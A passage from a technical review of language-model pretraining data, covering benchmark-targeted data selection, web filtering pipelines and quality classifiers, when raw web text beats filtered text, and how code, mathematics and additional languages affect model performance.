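The improvement was two to four times as large on the target benchmarks as on the others, where the smaller model's gain was less than the variation between training runs. When the researchers selected text from DCLM and varied how much they kept, accuracy on the target benchmarks rose steadily as the match improved, by about 14 points per bit, while accuracy on the other benchmarks showed no trend. A closer match in vocabulary can therefore raise benchmark scores without a comparable gain elsewhere.

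The gains do not come mainly from test questions in the training text. Kim and colleagues searched samples of the corpora for any 13 consecutive words from a benchmark and found matches for fewer than 0.3 percent of the questions in nine of twelve benchmarks. They also removed the matching documents from DCLM, selected text again and retrained a model. The retrained model kept 3.4 points of the 4.1-point gain. For BETR, removing test questions from the training text changed the average score by only 0.2 points.

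The word measure did not predict which corpus was better for grammar, arithmetic or languages other than English. It ignores word order, so it cannot detect whether a corpus contains sound reasoning or correct facts.

BETR provides another test, because its developers evaluated the same models on 39 more benchmarks. These models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| How the pages were selected | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
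|---|---|---|
| DCLM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Resemblance to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Resemblance to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Selecting pages that resembled the ten common benchmarks gave the best result on those ten and the worst on the other 39, so a developer who looked only at the common benchmarks would have chosen that corpus. However, DCLM's filter is not a neutral baseline, because its developers chose it by testing candidates on benchmarks, and the 39 come from their own evaluation suite.

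The last row is evidence against the strongest version of the objection. None of the ten common benchmarks influenced that selection, but the model trained on it still beat one trained on unfiltered text, which scored 63.3. The advantage was larger in shorter training runs (60.9 against 56.0). The score on the ten also rose as the selection covered more of the 39, although the first five made little difference. Selecting text for a wide range of tasks can evidently help with other tasks too.

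Some of this wider gain may come from the general style of benchmarks. In the same series of short runs, selecting pages that resembled computer-generated mathematics problems gave a score of 60.4, almost as high as selecting for the 39 benchmarks, even though most of the ten have little to do with mathematics. Selecting pages that resembled Wikipedia gave 55.9, no better than unfiltered text. This would make sense if training on short questions with short answers helps a model with any benchmark in that format.

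Kim and colleagues tried their method on a larger, 30-billion-parameter model in the second stage of its pretraining. The model started with a score of 71.2 on MMLU. Training on 200 billion tokens of the selected web text raised its score to 74.3, while training on about 2 trillion tokens of the usual mixture raised it to 75.6. They did not train a model on 200 billion tokens of the usual mixture, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the selection.

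Neither team tested whether the advantage of its selected text lasts through fine-tuning. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning almost eliminated a 30-point difference on film reviews between models trained on different corpora. An advantage that comes from familiar wording or question formats may disappear in the same way, since fine-tuning can teach both.

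## Does removing low-quality text help?

Removing low-quality text helps when a developer has more web text than compute to train on it, which is usually the case today. The benefit shrinks as models grow and train for longer. In small experiments with plenty of compute, models trained on raw web text end up better than models trained only on the text that passed the filter. Researchers can still only extrapolate whether this will happen with the largest models.

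### How a filtering pipeline works

A web corpus starts as HTML, the code browsers use to display a page. Hugging Face, the company that built the public web corpus FineWeb, reports that Common Crawl's April 2024 crawl contained 2.7 billion pages and 386 tebibytes of HTML. That is about 157,000 bytes per page, of which only about 7,000 are text if the estimate by Villalobos and colleagues is right. Common Crawl adds 3 to 5 billion pages every month, so each processing step has to use little compute per page.

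Developers usually turn the HTML into training text in five steps:

1. Text extraction. A program removes the code, menus and advertisements and keeps the main text. Minhas and Nigam (2026), in *Pulpie*, found that 70 percent of the blocks on a typical page are boilerplate. They estimate that their own extraction model cleans a billion pages for $7,900, compared with $159,000 for a rival of about equal accuracy.
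2. Language. A small classifier estimates how likely a page is to be in English, and the pipeline drops pages below a threshold.
3. Rules. One rule drops pages that repeat too many of their own lines, paragraphs or phrases. Another drops pages with fewer than two occurrences of common English words such as "the", "of" and "with", which are known as stop words.
4. Deduplication. The pipeline removes copies and near-copies of pages it has already kept.
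5. Quality classifier. A second classifier compares each page with a set of trusted examples, and the pipeline keeps only the pages with the highest scores.

Many developers also remove pages that contain benchmark questions. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Stanford's Marin project did this for a collection of 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication removed 2.13 trillion tokens, and filtering out text that matched any 13 consecutive words from a benchmark removed another 13.66 billion.

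DCLM, released in 2024, is the usual reference point for such pipelines. Its developers published 240 trillion tokens of raw text from Common Crawl so that researchers could try different filters on the same material. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* gives the share of a random 670-million-token sample that each of DCLM's filters keeps. The first three rows show each filter on its own.

| Filter | Share of text left | Tokens left |
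|---|---|---|
| English classifier | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Repetition rule | 45.3% | 304 million |
| Stop-word rule | 50.4% | 338 million |
| These three and similar rules together | 13% | 87 million |
| All the rules, deduplication and the quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

If the first three filters worked independently, they would leave about 6 percent of the text. The full set of rules leaves 13 percent, so the filters must often catch the same pages. A page in Chinese, for example, fails both the English test and the stop-word test. The first row also shows that much of what the pipeline discards is text in other languages, not junk.

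DCLM's pipeline keeps 3.8 trillion tokens of the whole pool, or 1.6 percent. This share is lower than for a smaller pool, partly because a larger one contains more duplicates.

### The evidence for filtering

In 2019, Google's T5 team found that its model scored lower on every test when trained on C4 without the filters. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, both from 2024, added stricter quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier was trained with explanations from a Reddit forum and answers to instructions as examples of high-quality text, while FineWeb-Edu's selected educational pages.

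The BETR study, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, shows the effect of DCLM's classifier on models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Both models in the table used text that had already passed the rules, so the difference between them comes from the classifier.

| Test | Rules only | Rules and DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.6 | 63.1 |
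| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 47.7 | 50.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 60.5 | 60.4 |
| PIQA (practical knowledge) | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| WebQuestions (short factual questions) | 25.6 | 24.4 |
| Average of ten tests | 63.3 | 64.8 |

MMLU alone accounts for more than half of the gain in the average, and four of the ten scores fell slightly. The classifier evidently favours pages that help with exam questions, which is useful but narrower than a general improvement in quality.

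The gain is larger in terms of compute than 1.5 points may suggest. Across many smaller runs, training on BETR's selection took 1.8 times less compute to reach the same average score than training on the DCLM classifier's selection, and 4.7 times less than training on text filtered only by the rules. These ratios imply that DCLM's classifier cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.6 compared with the rules alone.

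Filtering with a classifier can make a model worse if the classifier favors the wrong kind of text. In shorter training runs at the same model size, models trained on text filtered only by rules scored 56.0 on average. The average fell to 52.3 when a classifier selected pages that resembled code from GitHub, and to 52.6 when it selected pages that resembled scientific papers.

Strict filters also leave little text. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out that DCLM and FineWeb-Edu got their benchmark gains by removing 90 percent of the data, which limits their use in long training runs such as the 15-trillion-token run for Meta's Llama 3.1. The rest of the debate about filtering largely concerns this trade-off between the quality and quantity of text.

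### Ways to keep more text

Su and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA loosened the filter in three ways. They combined several quality classifiers, so that a high rating from any one of them was enough for a page to qualify. They stopped applying the rules to pages that the classifiers rated highly, which NVIDIA says increased the amount of text without hurting accuracy. They also had a language model rephrase pages, including poor ones. The resulting corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them machine-written. In MMLU scores, a model trained on it matched one trained on DCLM, and the corpus contains about four times as many unique tokens of human text as DCLM.

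The Olmo 3 paper compares two ways of selecting pages by quality. A flat cutoff includes every page above a threshold once, so it treats a page just above the threshold the same as the best page in the collection. The alternative includes several copies of the best pages and single copies of others. In small trial runs with the same total number of training tokens, repeating the best pages gave better results, so the developers used that method for the final mix.

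Suppose a developer wants 250 billion training tokens from a pool of 1 trillion. A flat cutoff takes the best quarter of the pool once. The alternative could take four copies of the best 5 percent, or 200 billion tokens, and fill the remaining 50 billion with single copies of the next-best pages. This mix has only 100 billion unique tokens, so for the same length of training, the method is stricter than the flat cutoff. It keeps more text only when the training run is long enough to include the weaker pages. The models tested had at most 1 billion parameters, and the repetition may hurt larger models more.

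Marin's developers also sort text into 200 groups by topic and quality and set how often each group is sampled during training. Low-quality groups can stay in the mix because, as Held puts it, "much of what the model encounters in the world will be messy".

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) replaces both the extraction program and the filter with a language model. The model receives raw HTML and a written description of useful training text, then either turns the page into clean text or discards it. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. If DCLM's pipeline keeps 1.6 percent of the text, the new method's output would equal roughly a fifth of it.

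Models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters had up to 12.9 percent lower bits per byte after training on this text than on either of the other two corpora. So developers do not always have to choose between more text and better text. Existing pipelines seem to lose a lot of good text through crude extraction and filtering. The comparison does not show which step loses more, because the new method replaces both.

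Running a large language model on billions of pages would be very expensive, so Liang trained three small models, used in sequence, to imitate it. The largest has only 68 million parameters. Their decisions about which pages to keep match the large model's 94.6 percent of the time. Training on the text they selected lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3 to 9.1 percent for the two larger models tested. The small models also made it practical to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens. Even the largest model tested on this text was small, so the results do not show how much the cleaner text would help a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

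### What a quality classifier selects

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first released in October 2025, gives evidence that quality classifiers help mainly by removing bad pages rather than by finding pages that resemble their trusted examples.

An ideal classifier of this kind gives a page x the score:

score = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_trusted is how common such pages are in the trusted set, and p_web is how common they are on the web. Suppose news summaries make up 2 percent of the trusted set and 4 percent of the web, while worked physics problems make up 1 percent of the trusted set and 0.1 percent of the web. The summaries score 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33, and the physics problems score 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91. The physics problems score higher even though the trusted set contains twice as many summaries. A page can therefore get a high score because similar pages are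 rare on the web, even if they are also uncommon in the trusted set.

The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of text, using several trusted sets. They chose the amounts so that no model had to repeat any text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the selection became stricter. If the selected text had also become more like the trusted set, the models should have become better at predicting that set. For most of the sets, their predictions improved at first and then got worse. For two sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on unselected web pages.

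The researchers then divided one trusted set into ten parts by the classifier's scores. As the selection became stricter, models kept getting better at predicting the highest-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part. The trusted set contained some ordinary web-like pages, and the classifier selected against that kind of text too. This also explains their finding that training on the selected web pages can work better than training on the trusted set, even when the trusted set is large enough.

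The BETR experiments fit the view that filtering helps mainly by removing the worst pages, rather than by finding a single body of excellent ones. DCLM's classifier and the version of BETR aimed at 39 varied benchmarks agreed on only 32 percent of the pages they rated in the top tenth, yet the two resulting models had nearly identical scores. A more accurate classifier did not select better training text either. A language model with 302 million parameters recognised BETR's target pages in 82.4 percent of cases and a much simpler classifier in 75.4 percent, but training on the simpler one's selections gave a slightly higher score on the ten benchmarks (62.2 against 61.6).

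Part of the benefit on benchmarks may also be spurious. A 2026 paper on Gaperon, a family of English and French models, found that neural quality filters increase the share of benchmark questions in the training text. This is probably because the filters rate pages of clear questions and answers highly. In the BETR experiments, however, removing pages that contained benchmark questions hardly changed the benchmark scores.

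### Training on raw web text

If classifiers help by removing noise, their value depends on how much noise harms a model. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, published by three Stanford researchers in May 2026, tests how much harm it does. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods given more compute tend to overtake methods based on human judgement.

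Most studies compare corpora at a fixed amount of compute. The Stanford researchers instead asked how good a model each corpus could produce if compute were no object:

best loss = the lowest loss over all model sizes and lengths of training

They could not train on all 240 trillion tokens of the DCLM pool, so they took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens. For the main experiment, they applied each of the five filters in the table above separately to the smallest sample. They then trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on each filtered version and on the unfiltered sample, repeating the text as often as necessary. Other experiments in the study used models with up to 7 billion parameters. They adjusted weight decay for each model to limit the harm from repetition.

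The result depended on model size. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the raw sample than on any of the four larger filtered corpora, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the sample. Its loss on the raw sample was still falling but showed no sign of catching up. At about 330 million parameters and above, models trained for long enough did better on the raw sample than on any of the five filtered corpora. Larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on the raw sample.

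The researchers measured this loss on English web pages from C4, educational pages from FineWeb-Edu and machine-written textbook-style text. All three are clean, so the raw text made models better at predicting clean text, not just spam. Results on three easy benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

The filtered corpora were much smaller than the raw sample, and a model that has already trained on a good page many times can learn more from a new, poor page than from another repetition. So this result doesn't mean that a poor page is as useful for training as a good one. The comparison put DCLM's full pipeline at the greatest disadvantage, because it left only 14 million tokens for a model with up to a billion parameters. The researchers therefore repeated that part with 100 million tokens of DCLM text, and the raw sample and the looser filters still did better. The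 raw sample was still nearly seven times as large, but some difference in size is unavoidable because a strict filter always removes text.

With little compute, the order reversed, and the raw sample was the worst choice. The paper cites an earlier study by Fang and colleagues, which also found that when compute was limited, repeating high-quality text worked better than training on more of a loosely filtered corpus.

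### Adding junk on purpose

The researchers next added two kinds of text that were worse than anything a filter would normally let through. For the first, they made up 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and joined them in random order, so the text contained nothing to learn about language. For the second, they took extra web pages and shuffled the words within each page.

Both kinds of junk made the 15-million-parameter model worse, however long it trained. Larger models were much less affected. The gap between models trained with and without random strings narrowed as the models grew.

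The shuffled pages helped the 330-million-parameter model, which reached a lower loss with them than without them after about 11 billion training tokens. The one exception was the model trained with the largest addition, eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. It had not caught up after 100 billion tokens, although its loss was still falling. The researchers suggest that shuffled pages still show which words belong together. For example, after shuffling, "France" and "Paris" in the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" are still next to or near each other.

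Shuffling did cause one lasting harm. The model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage on the first token of a document, where there is no context yet to show whether the words will be in order. A few words later, there was enough context for the model to adjust its predictions.

The researchers offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. It can learn a limited number of patterns, r, and each pattern has a strength, σ, which reflects how common it is and how much it affects the text. The patterns in different kinds of text don't overlap. If there are ρ patterns, numbered from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is:

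error = noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ᵨ

The model learns the strongest patterns it has room for and misses the rest. For example, if the training text contains two useful patterns with strengths of 3 and 1 and a junk pattern with a strength of 2, a model with room for two patterns learns the stronger useful pattern and the junk one. Filtering out the junk would let it learn both useful patterns. A model with room for three patterns learns them all, so filtering doesn't help it. Transformers are far more complicated, but this example is consistent with the experimental results.

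Neither the experiments nor this model covers text that looks reliable and is wrong. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn it. For such cases, the researchers derive a condition under which filtering helps:

improvement = −log(p + (1 − p) · w/c)

In this formula, p is the share of relevant passages that give the correct answer, w is the share of wrong passages that the filter keeps, and c is the share of correct passages that it keeps. Filtering helps only if w is smaller than c. If 90 percent of passages are correct and the filter keeps half of the correct ones and a tenth of the wrong ones, the share of correct passages rises from 90 to 98 percent. But a very strict filter that keeps 2 percent of the correct passages and 3 percent of the wrong ones lowers the share from 90 to 86 percent.

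To find out how common wrong passages are, the researchers searched the web text for keywords from MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model judge the matching pages. For each astronomy question, an average of 2.03 pages supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. For each world religions question, an average of 5.89 pages supported the correct answer and none contradicted it. Most pages did neither. The check was small and the subjects had unusual keywords, so it is weak evidence about topics where misinformation is common. Developers also remove toxic or dangerous text for reasons unrelated to loss.

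### How the best filter depends on compute

The two sets of results fit together once compute is taken into account. The BETR study, published in July 2025, had already measured how strict a filter should be at different budgets. Its researchers used BETR to rank the pages of Nemotron-CC, kept the best 3, 10, 30 or 100 percent of tokens, and compared models trained on each. The best share to keep followed this formula:

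best share (in percent) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ · C^0.25

C is the number of operations in training. The exponent of 0.25 means that the share doubles each time compute grows sixteenfold.

| Training compute | Best share to keep, by the formula |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2% |
| 10²⁰ | 4% |
| 10²¹ | 7% |
| 10²² | 13% |
| 10²³ | 22% |
| 10²⁴ | 40% |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 100% |

The formula is based on models trained with at most 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the last four rows are extrapolations. For the larger Olmo 3 model, whose main training stage took about 10²⁴ operations, the formula gives 40 percent. Its developers kept about a third of the web pages in their pool, which is fairly close, although they ranked pages differently and repeated the best ones.

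Patel and Han doubted whether their twelvefold gain from better corpora would hold for large models. The first row supports that doubt, because they used 10¹⁹ operations, a budget at which very strict filters work best. In the BETR experiments, the advantage of filtering also shrank with longer training at a fixed model size. Keeping the best tenth of the text raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 6.3 points when it trained on 140 billion tokens, but by only 3.2 points with ten times as much training.

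Looser filters work better at larger budgets for two reasons. Larger models can learn more from imperfect text, and strict filters leave too little text for a long training run. The BETR fits isolate the first effect, because they assume unlimited text. But the best tenth of Nemotron-CC contains only 630 billion tokens, so a developer who wanted to train on 15 trillion would have to repeat it 24 times. The fits don't account for the harm from this repetition, so the best filter in practice may be looser than they predict.

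However, the formula applies when model size and training tokens both grow with the compute budget, in the proportion that minimises loss. When the BETR researchers kept model size fixed and only trained for longer, the best share of text to keep rose much more slowly. Most developers now train fairly small models on very large amounts of text, so they may want a stricter filter than the table suggests.

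### When would no filter be best?

The Stanford researchers estimate that, for the whole DCLM pool, training on raw text would overtake training on filtered text at about 10³⁰ operations. This is about 25,000 times the budget at which the BETR formula reaches 100 percent, but the two figures refer to different filters. In the BETR experiments, keeping 100 percent meant keeping all of a corpus that had already been cleaned. The Stanford estimate is for dropping the simple cleaning rules as well and training on all the spam, broken pages and foreign-language text. Together, the estimates suggest that quality classifiers would stop being useful long before the simple rules did.

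The estimate of 10³⁰ comes from experiments with larger samples that compared raw text only with text that had passed the rules. For a model with 1 billion parameters, raw text became the better training data after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten passes over 10 billion. These amount to about 0.7, 6 and 100 billion training tokens, so a sample 15 times as large needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. For a model with 80 million parameters, raw text could be better with the smallest sample but apparently not with the largest.

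One extrapolation of this trend to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and another assumed four passes over the text. Both gave about 10³⁰ operations, and the fitted lines matched the measured points very closely. But the two assumptions imply very different training runs. By the usual rule for compute, the first implies training a model with about 17 trillion parameters on the whole pool about 42 times, while the second implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The agreement between the totals is somewhat reassuring, but the largest sample in the experiments was 24,000 times smaller than the pool.

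The researchers estimate that the largest training runs so far used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the crossover would need about 2,000 times as many. They cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030, which is still only a tenth of what the crossover would need. By their estimate, filtering is better for any model that a developer could train today.

The crossover could also move. The researchers tested only ordinary transformers without fine-tuning, and they suggest that mixture-of-experts models may be more sensitive to poor text. They compared the raw pool with a fixed set of rules, not with current alternatives such as sampling better pages more often or having a language model extract the text. If those methods recover much of the useful text the rules discard, models trained on raw text would need even more compute to do better. The pool also dates from before 2023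 and probably contains little text written by language models. Newer crawls contain more, and the researchers do not know whether this would make unfiltered text worse.

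## What do code, mathematics and additional languages contribute?

Code in the corpus makes a model better at programming and at some tasks that involve formal notation or arithmetic. The evidence that code improves reasoning in general has weakened, and when the number of training tokens is fixed, adding code seems to make models slightly worse at mathematics. Mathematical text helps with mathematics, but how much it helps depends on how well developers extract it from web pages. Adding languages does little harm to a model's performance in the languages already in the corpus, if the amount of text in those languages isn't reduced and the model is large enough.

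### The belief that code improves reasoning

Meta raised the share of code in its pretraining text from 4.5 percent for Llama 2 to 17 percent for Llama 3. Developers want models that can program, and many also believe that training on code helps a model reason about other things. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, give some reasons why it might. Code is highly structured, programmers usually check it for errors, and it uses the same named parts in many combinations. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model, called the idea that code improves reasoning "popular yet unverified".

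The early evidence was confounded. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared two models with 2.6 billion parameters, one trained on text and the other on text and code. The model trained with code did better on most reasoning tasks, but Petty and colleagues point out that it was also trained on more data, about 42 billion tokens compared with 26.5 billion for the text-only model.

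The main experiment behind the belief came out in 2024. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 470 million parameters trained on different combinations of code and text. One model was trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion tokens that were 90 percent text. It scored 8.8 percent higher on a set of reasoning tests than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Another model, trained first on an equal mix of code and text and then on mostly text, scored 8.2 percent higher than the text-only model on reasoning and 4.1 percent higher on questions about world knowledge. These gains are relative, so a rise from 50 to 54 points counts as 8 percent.

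These gains depend on the order of training, and the other results from Aryabumi and colleagues support code much less strongly than the 8.2 percent gain their paper is known for. A model trained on the equal mix throughout gained only 3.2 percent on reasoning, and the published ratios imply that it lost about 15 percent on world knowledge. They also trained six models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, with different shares of code. With 25 percent code, reasoning improved by 3.4 percent and world knowledge fell by 3.4 percent. With 75 percent code, world knowledge fell by 31 percent.

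The kind of code mattered too. For models trained only on code, replacing 15 percent of the code with GitHub issues, programming questions and notebooks raised reasoning scores by 6.3 percent. Those documents mix code with prose, which became important in a later study.

### Replacing text with code, or adding code to it

When the number of training tokens is fixed, including more text from one source leaves fewer tokens for the others. Suppose a developer trains on 1 trillion tokens, of which 20 percent are code and 10 percent are mathematics. Removing the code frees 200 billion tokens. If the developer divides these among the other sources in proportion, each grows by a quarter, and the mathematics goes from 100 billion to 125 billion tokens. The model without code may then do better at mathematics only because it was trained on more mathematics.

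Petty and colleagues separated the effect of having less prose from any harm done by the code itself. They trained models with 374 million parameters, using five random seeds for each mixture. In one set of runs, they replaced prose with code and kept the total at 132 billion tokens. In the other, they added code to 132 billion tokens of prose.

In both designs, code helped the models translate English sentences into a formal notation. On the hardest examples that the models could partly solve, the fitted trend rose about 15 points from no code to all code. Code also improved arithmetic, but when it replaced prose, the benefit peaked at 40 to 50 percent code.

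Other abilities got worse in both designs, including turning active sentences into passive ones and answering simple factual questions such as how many legs a horse has. The second design removed no prose, so the loss of prose cannot fully explain the decline, at least for models this small. Across a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, replacing prose with code had no statistically significant effect on the average score, but it made the results more spread out, with clear gains on some tasks.

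*DeepSeekMath* also kept the amount of relevant text constant, training an existing model further on 150 billion tokens of mathematics, either alone or with 400 billion tokens of code.

| Further training | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) | MATH, solved by writing Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 20.5% | 13.1% | 6.5% |
| Code first, then mathematics | 21.9% | 15.3% | 9.4% |
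| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6% | 12.1% | 13.5% |

Adding code to the training text lowered scores when the model solved problems without writing a program, even though it was trained on just as much mathematics, but doubled the score when it could write a program to find the answer. Training on code first gave a small gain on every test, though that model was also trained on 400 billion more tokens than the one trained only on mathematics.

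### The 2026 test of pure code

In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier researchers had defined code too broadly. They assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and divided it into seven parts: web pages, code, documents that mix code with prose, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. The code part contained only programs, with comments and explanations removed. A notebook containing both an explanation of a calculation and the code to run it went into the mixed part.

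They then trained mixture-of-experts models from scratch, with and without the pure code. When they removed the code, they increased all the other parts in proportion to keep the total number of training tokens the same. The full pool contains 10 trillion tokens, but the models probably trained on only a fraction of it. Each run made 24,000 updates on batches of 2,048 sequences, so covering the whole pool would have required sequences of about 200,000 tokens.

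In the main comparison, the model trained with code was far better at programming but scored 14.38 percent lower on mathematics. The relative loss was 22.64 percent on MATH and 47.16 percent on OlympiadBench, a set of very hard competition problems, while the GSM8K score hardly changed. Scores on HellaSwag (everyday scenes) and PIQA (practical knowledge) fell by a little over 2 percent.

Zhao and colleagues also published individual scores for four models of other sizes and designs. The averages below are the means of those scores, because the published averages do not match them. "Dense" models are the ordinary kind, which use all their parameters for every token.

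| Model | Mathematics average, with / without code | MATH, with / without code | OlympiadBench, with / without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 32 experts | 33.8 / 35.9 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 |
| Mixture of 16 experts | 30.4 / 31.3 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 42.5 / 43.9 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 24.1 / 25.4 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 |

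All four models scored only 3 to 6 percent higher in mathematics without code. On OlympiadBench, all four did better with code, the opposite of the main result, but scores on that test are so low that a few questions can change them by a large percentage. The results therefore seem to support the claim that pure code does not help mathematics at a fixed budget, but not the claim that it badly damages performance on the hardest mathematics.

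Including code in the pretraining data lowered knowledge scores most in the smallest model. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 34.0 with code and 47.4 without it. The 5-billion-parameter model scored 75.0 with code and 78.8 without it.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gains in earlier studies came from documents that combine code, prose and mathematics. This would fit the benefit that Aryabumi and colleagues got from notebooks and programming questions. But the 2026 experiment does not test this explanation directly, because both conditions included the mixed documents. Showing that these documents cause the improvement would require removing them also.

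An experiment by the same team offers some indirect support. The team trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from other text, then used it to find mathematical documents with code-like visible structure, such as numbered steps and indented derivations. It replaced part of the mathematical text with these documents, keeping the total share of mathematics constant. Mathematics scores rose by 17.56 percent on average, but scores fell by 6.29 percent on GSM8K and by about 1 percent on programming. The selected documents were also much longer than typical ones and included more steps, so the effect of the layout itself is hard to isolate.

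*The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares mixtures with 25, 35 and 45 percent code and finds a similar pattern for everyday knowledge. Among models with 1 billion parameters, those trained on more code scored lower on HellaSwag and PIQA but somewhat higher on questions about social situations. These correlations are rough because they are based on only three shares of code, and the paper warns that small-scale results about mixtures may not carry over to larger models.

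### Removing one source at a time

A developer can also train on every source except one and see which abilities suffer. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) at Meta did this while developing reasoning models with fewer than a billion parameters. They sampled every source equally and repeated no text, so a large source could not seem more useful just because the model saw more of it. They measured loss on three sets of sample documents, covering code, mathematics and general knowledge.

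| Source removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | The largest increase in loss on all three sets |
| StarCoder (code) | Clearly worse on code, and also worse on mathematics |
| OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages) | Worse mainly on mathematics |
| Wikipedia | Little change on code or mathematics |

The team thinks FineWeb-Edu matters most because web pages cover and connect so many subjects. However, the test favoured FineWeb-Edu, because the team kept only text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly when building the three sets of sample documents. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu had seen more text of that kind.

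The StarCoder result seems to contradict the finding that pure code competes with mathematics. This may be partly because the mathematical sample drew on Algebraic Stack, a collection of mathematical code. A model trained on a lot of code will predict such documents better, whether or not it can solve more problems. *MobileLLM-R1* measured loss in these experiments, while the 2026 study measured correct answers.

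### Better mathematical text

Websites store equations in several formats, and ordinary tools for turning web pages into plain text often drop or garble them. In *Nemotron-CC-Math*, Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA went back to the original HTML of 230 million pages that other projects had identified as mathematical. They used a text-only browser to preserve the layout, then had a language model remove menus and rewrite every equation in one format. The resulting corpus has 133 billion tokens.

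Researchers compared a newer mathematical corpus with older ones by taking an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 9 trillion tokens and training it on 300 billion more. Mathematics always made up 30 percent of the mix, and only the choice of mathematical corpus changed.

| Mathematical corpus | Size in tokens | MATH | Programming (MBPP+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 133 billion | 44.2 | 43.5 |
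| FineMath | 34 billion | 34.6 | 29.2 |
| MegaMath-Web | 264 billion | 31.6 | 38.9 |

Size does not explain the differences, since the largest corpus gave the lowest MATH score. Repetition probably doesn't either, because training used 90 billion tokens of mathematics, which took fewer than three passes through FineMath. On GSM8K, where the scores were close to 80, the advantage over FineMath was only 0.6 points.

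Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute the programming gains in the last column to code snippets, which they found in about 4.3 million of their documents. Older extraction tools had often damaged or removed this code. The gains are therefore not clear evidence that mathematics itself teaches programming. The experiment also compares mathematical corpora only with one another, so it cannot show what a model would lose without any mathematics.

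### The curse of multilinguality

When developers add languages to a model of fixed size, its performance in each language can get worse. Researchers have called this the curse of multilinguality since 2020. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) describes the usual explanation, which is that a model shares many parameters among its languages but needs some for each language's own words and grammar. Each new language uses up more parameters, so a small model runs out first.

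Languages can also help one another, because something a model learns from French text may be useful in Spanish. The largest set of measurements is in *ATLAS*, by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), who ran 774 training experiments. To measure how much a second language helps, they trained one model on a single language for 42 billion tokens. Then they trained another on an equal mix of two languages and recorded how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss in the first language:

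score = (2 × 42 billion − tokens needed) / 42 billion

If the second language has no effect, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the first language, and the score is 0. The score is +0.5 if the model needs 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

Longpre and colleagues score how training on one language affects learning of another for all pairings of 38 languages, although they measured only 80 pairings directly and estimated the rest from related training results. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison, followed by French with 16 and Spanish with 13. A second language usually slowed learning of the first, but less so when the two shared a script. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. The benefit was often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much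 one language helped another did not predict how much the other helped it, though French and Spanish helped each other about equally.

They then varied the number of languages and fitted a version of the usual loss formula:

loss = E + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens *per language*. The positive exponent means that adding languages raises the loss from limited model size, and the negative exponent means that it lowers the loss from limited text, because what the model learns from one language helps it with others. With four times as many languages, the model-size term grows by about 16 percent and the text term shrinks by about 5 percent.

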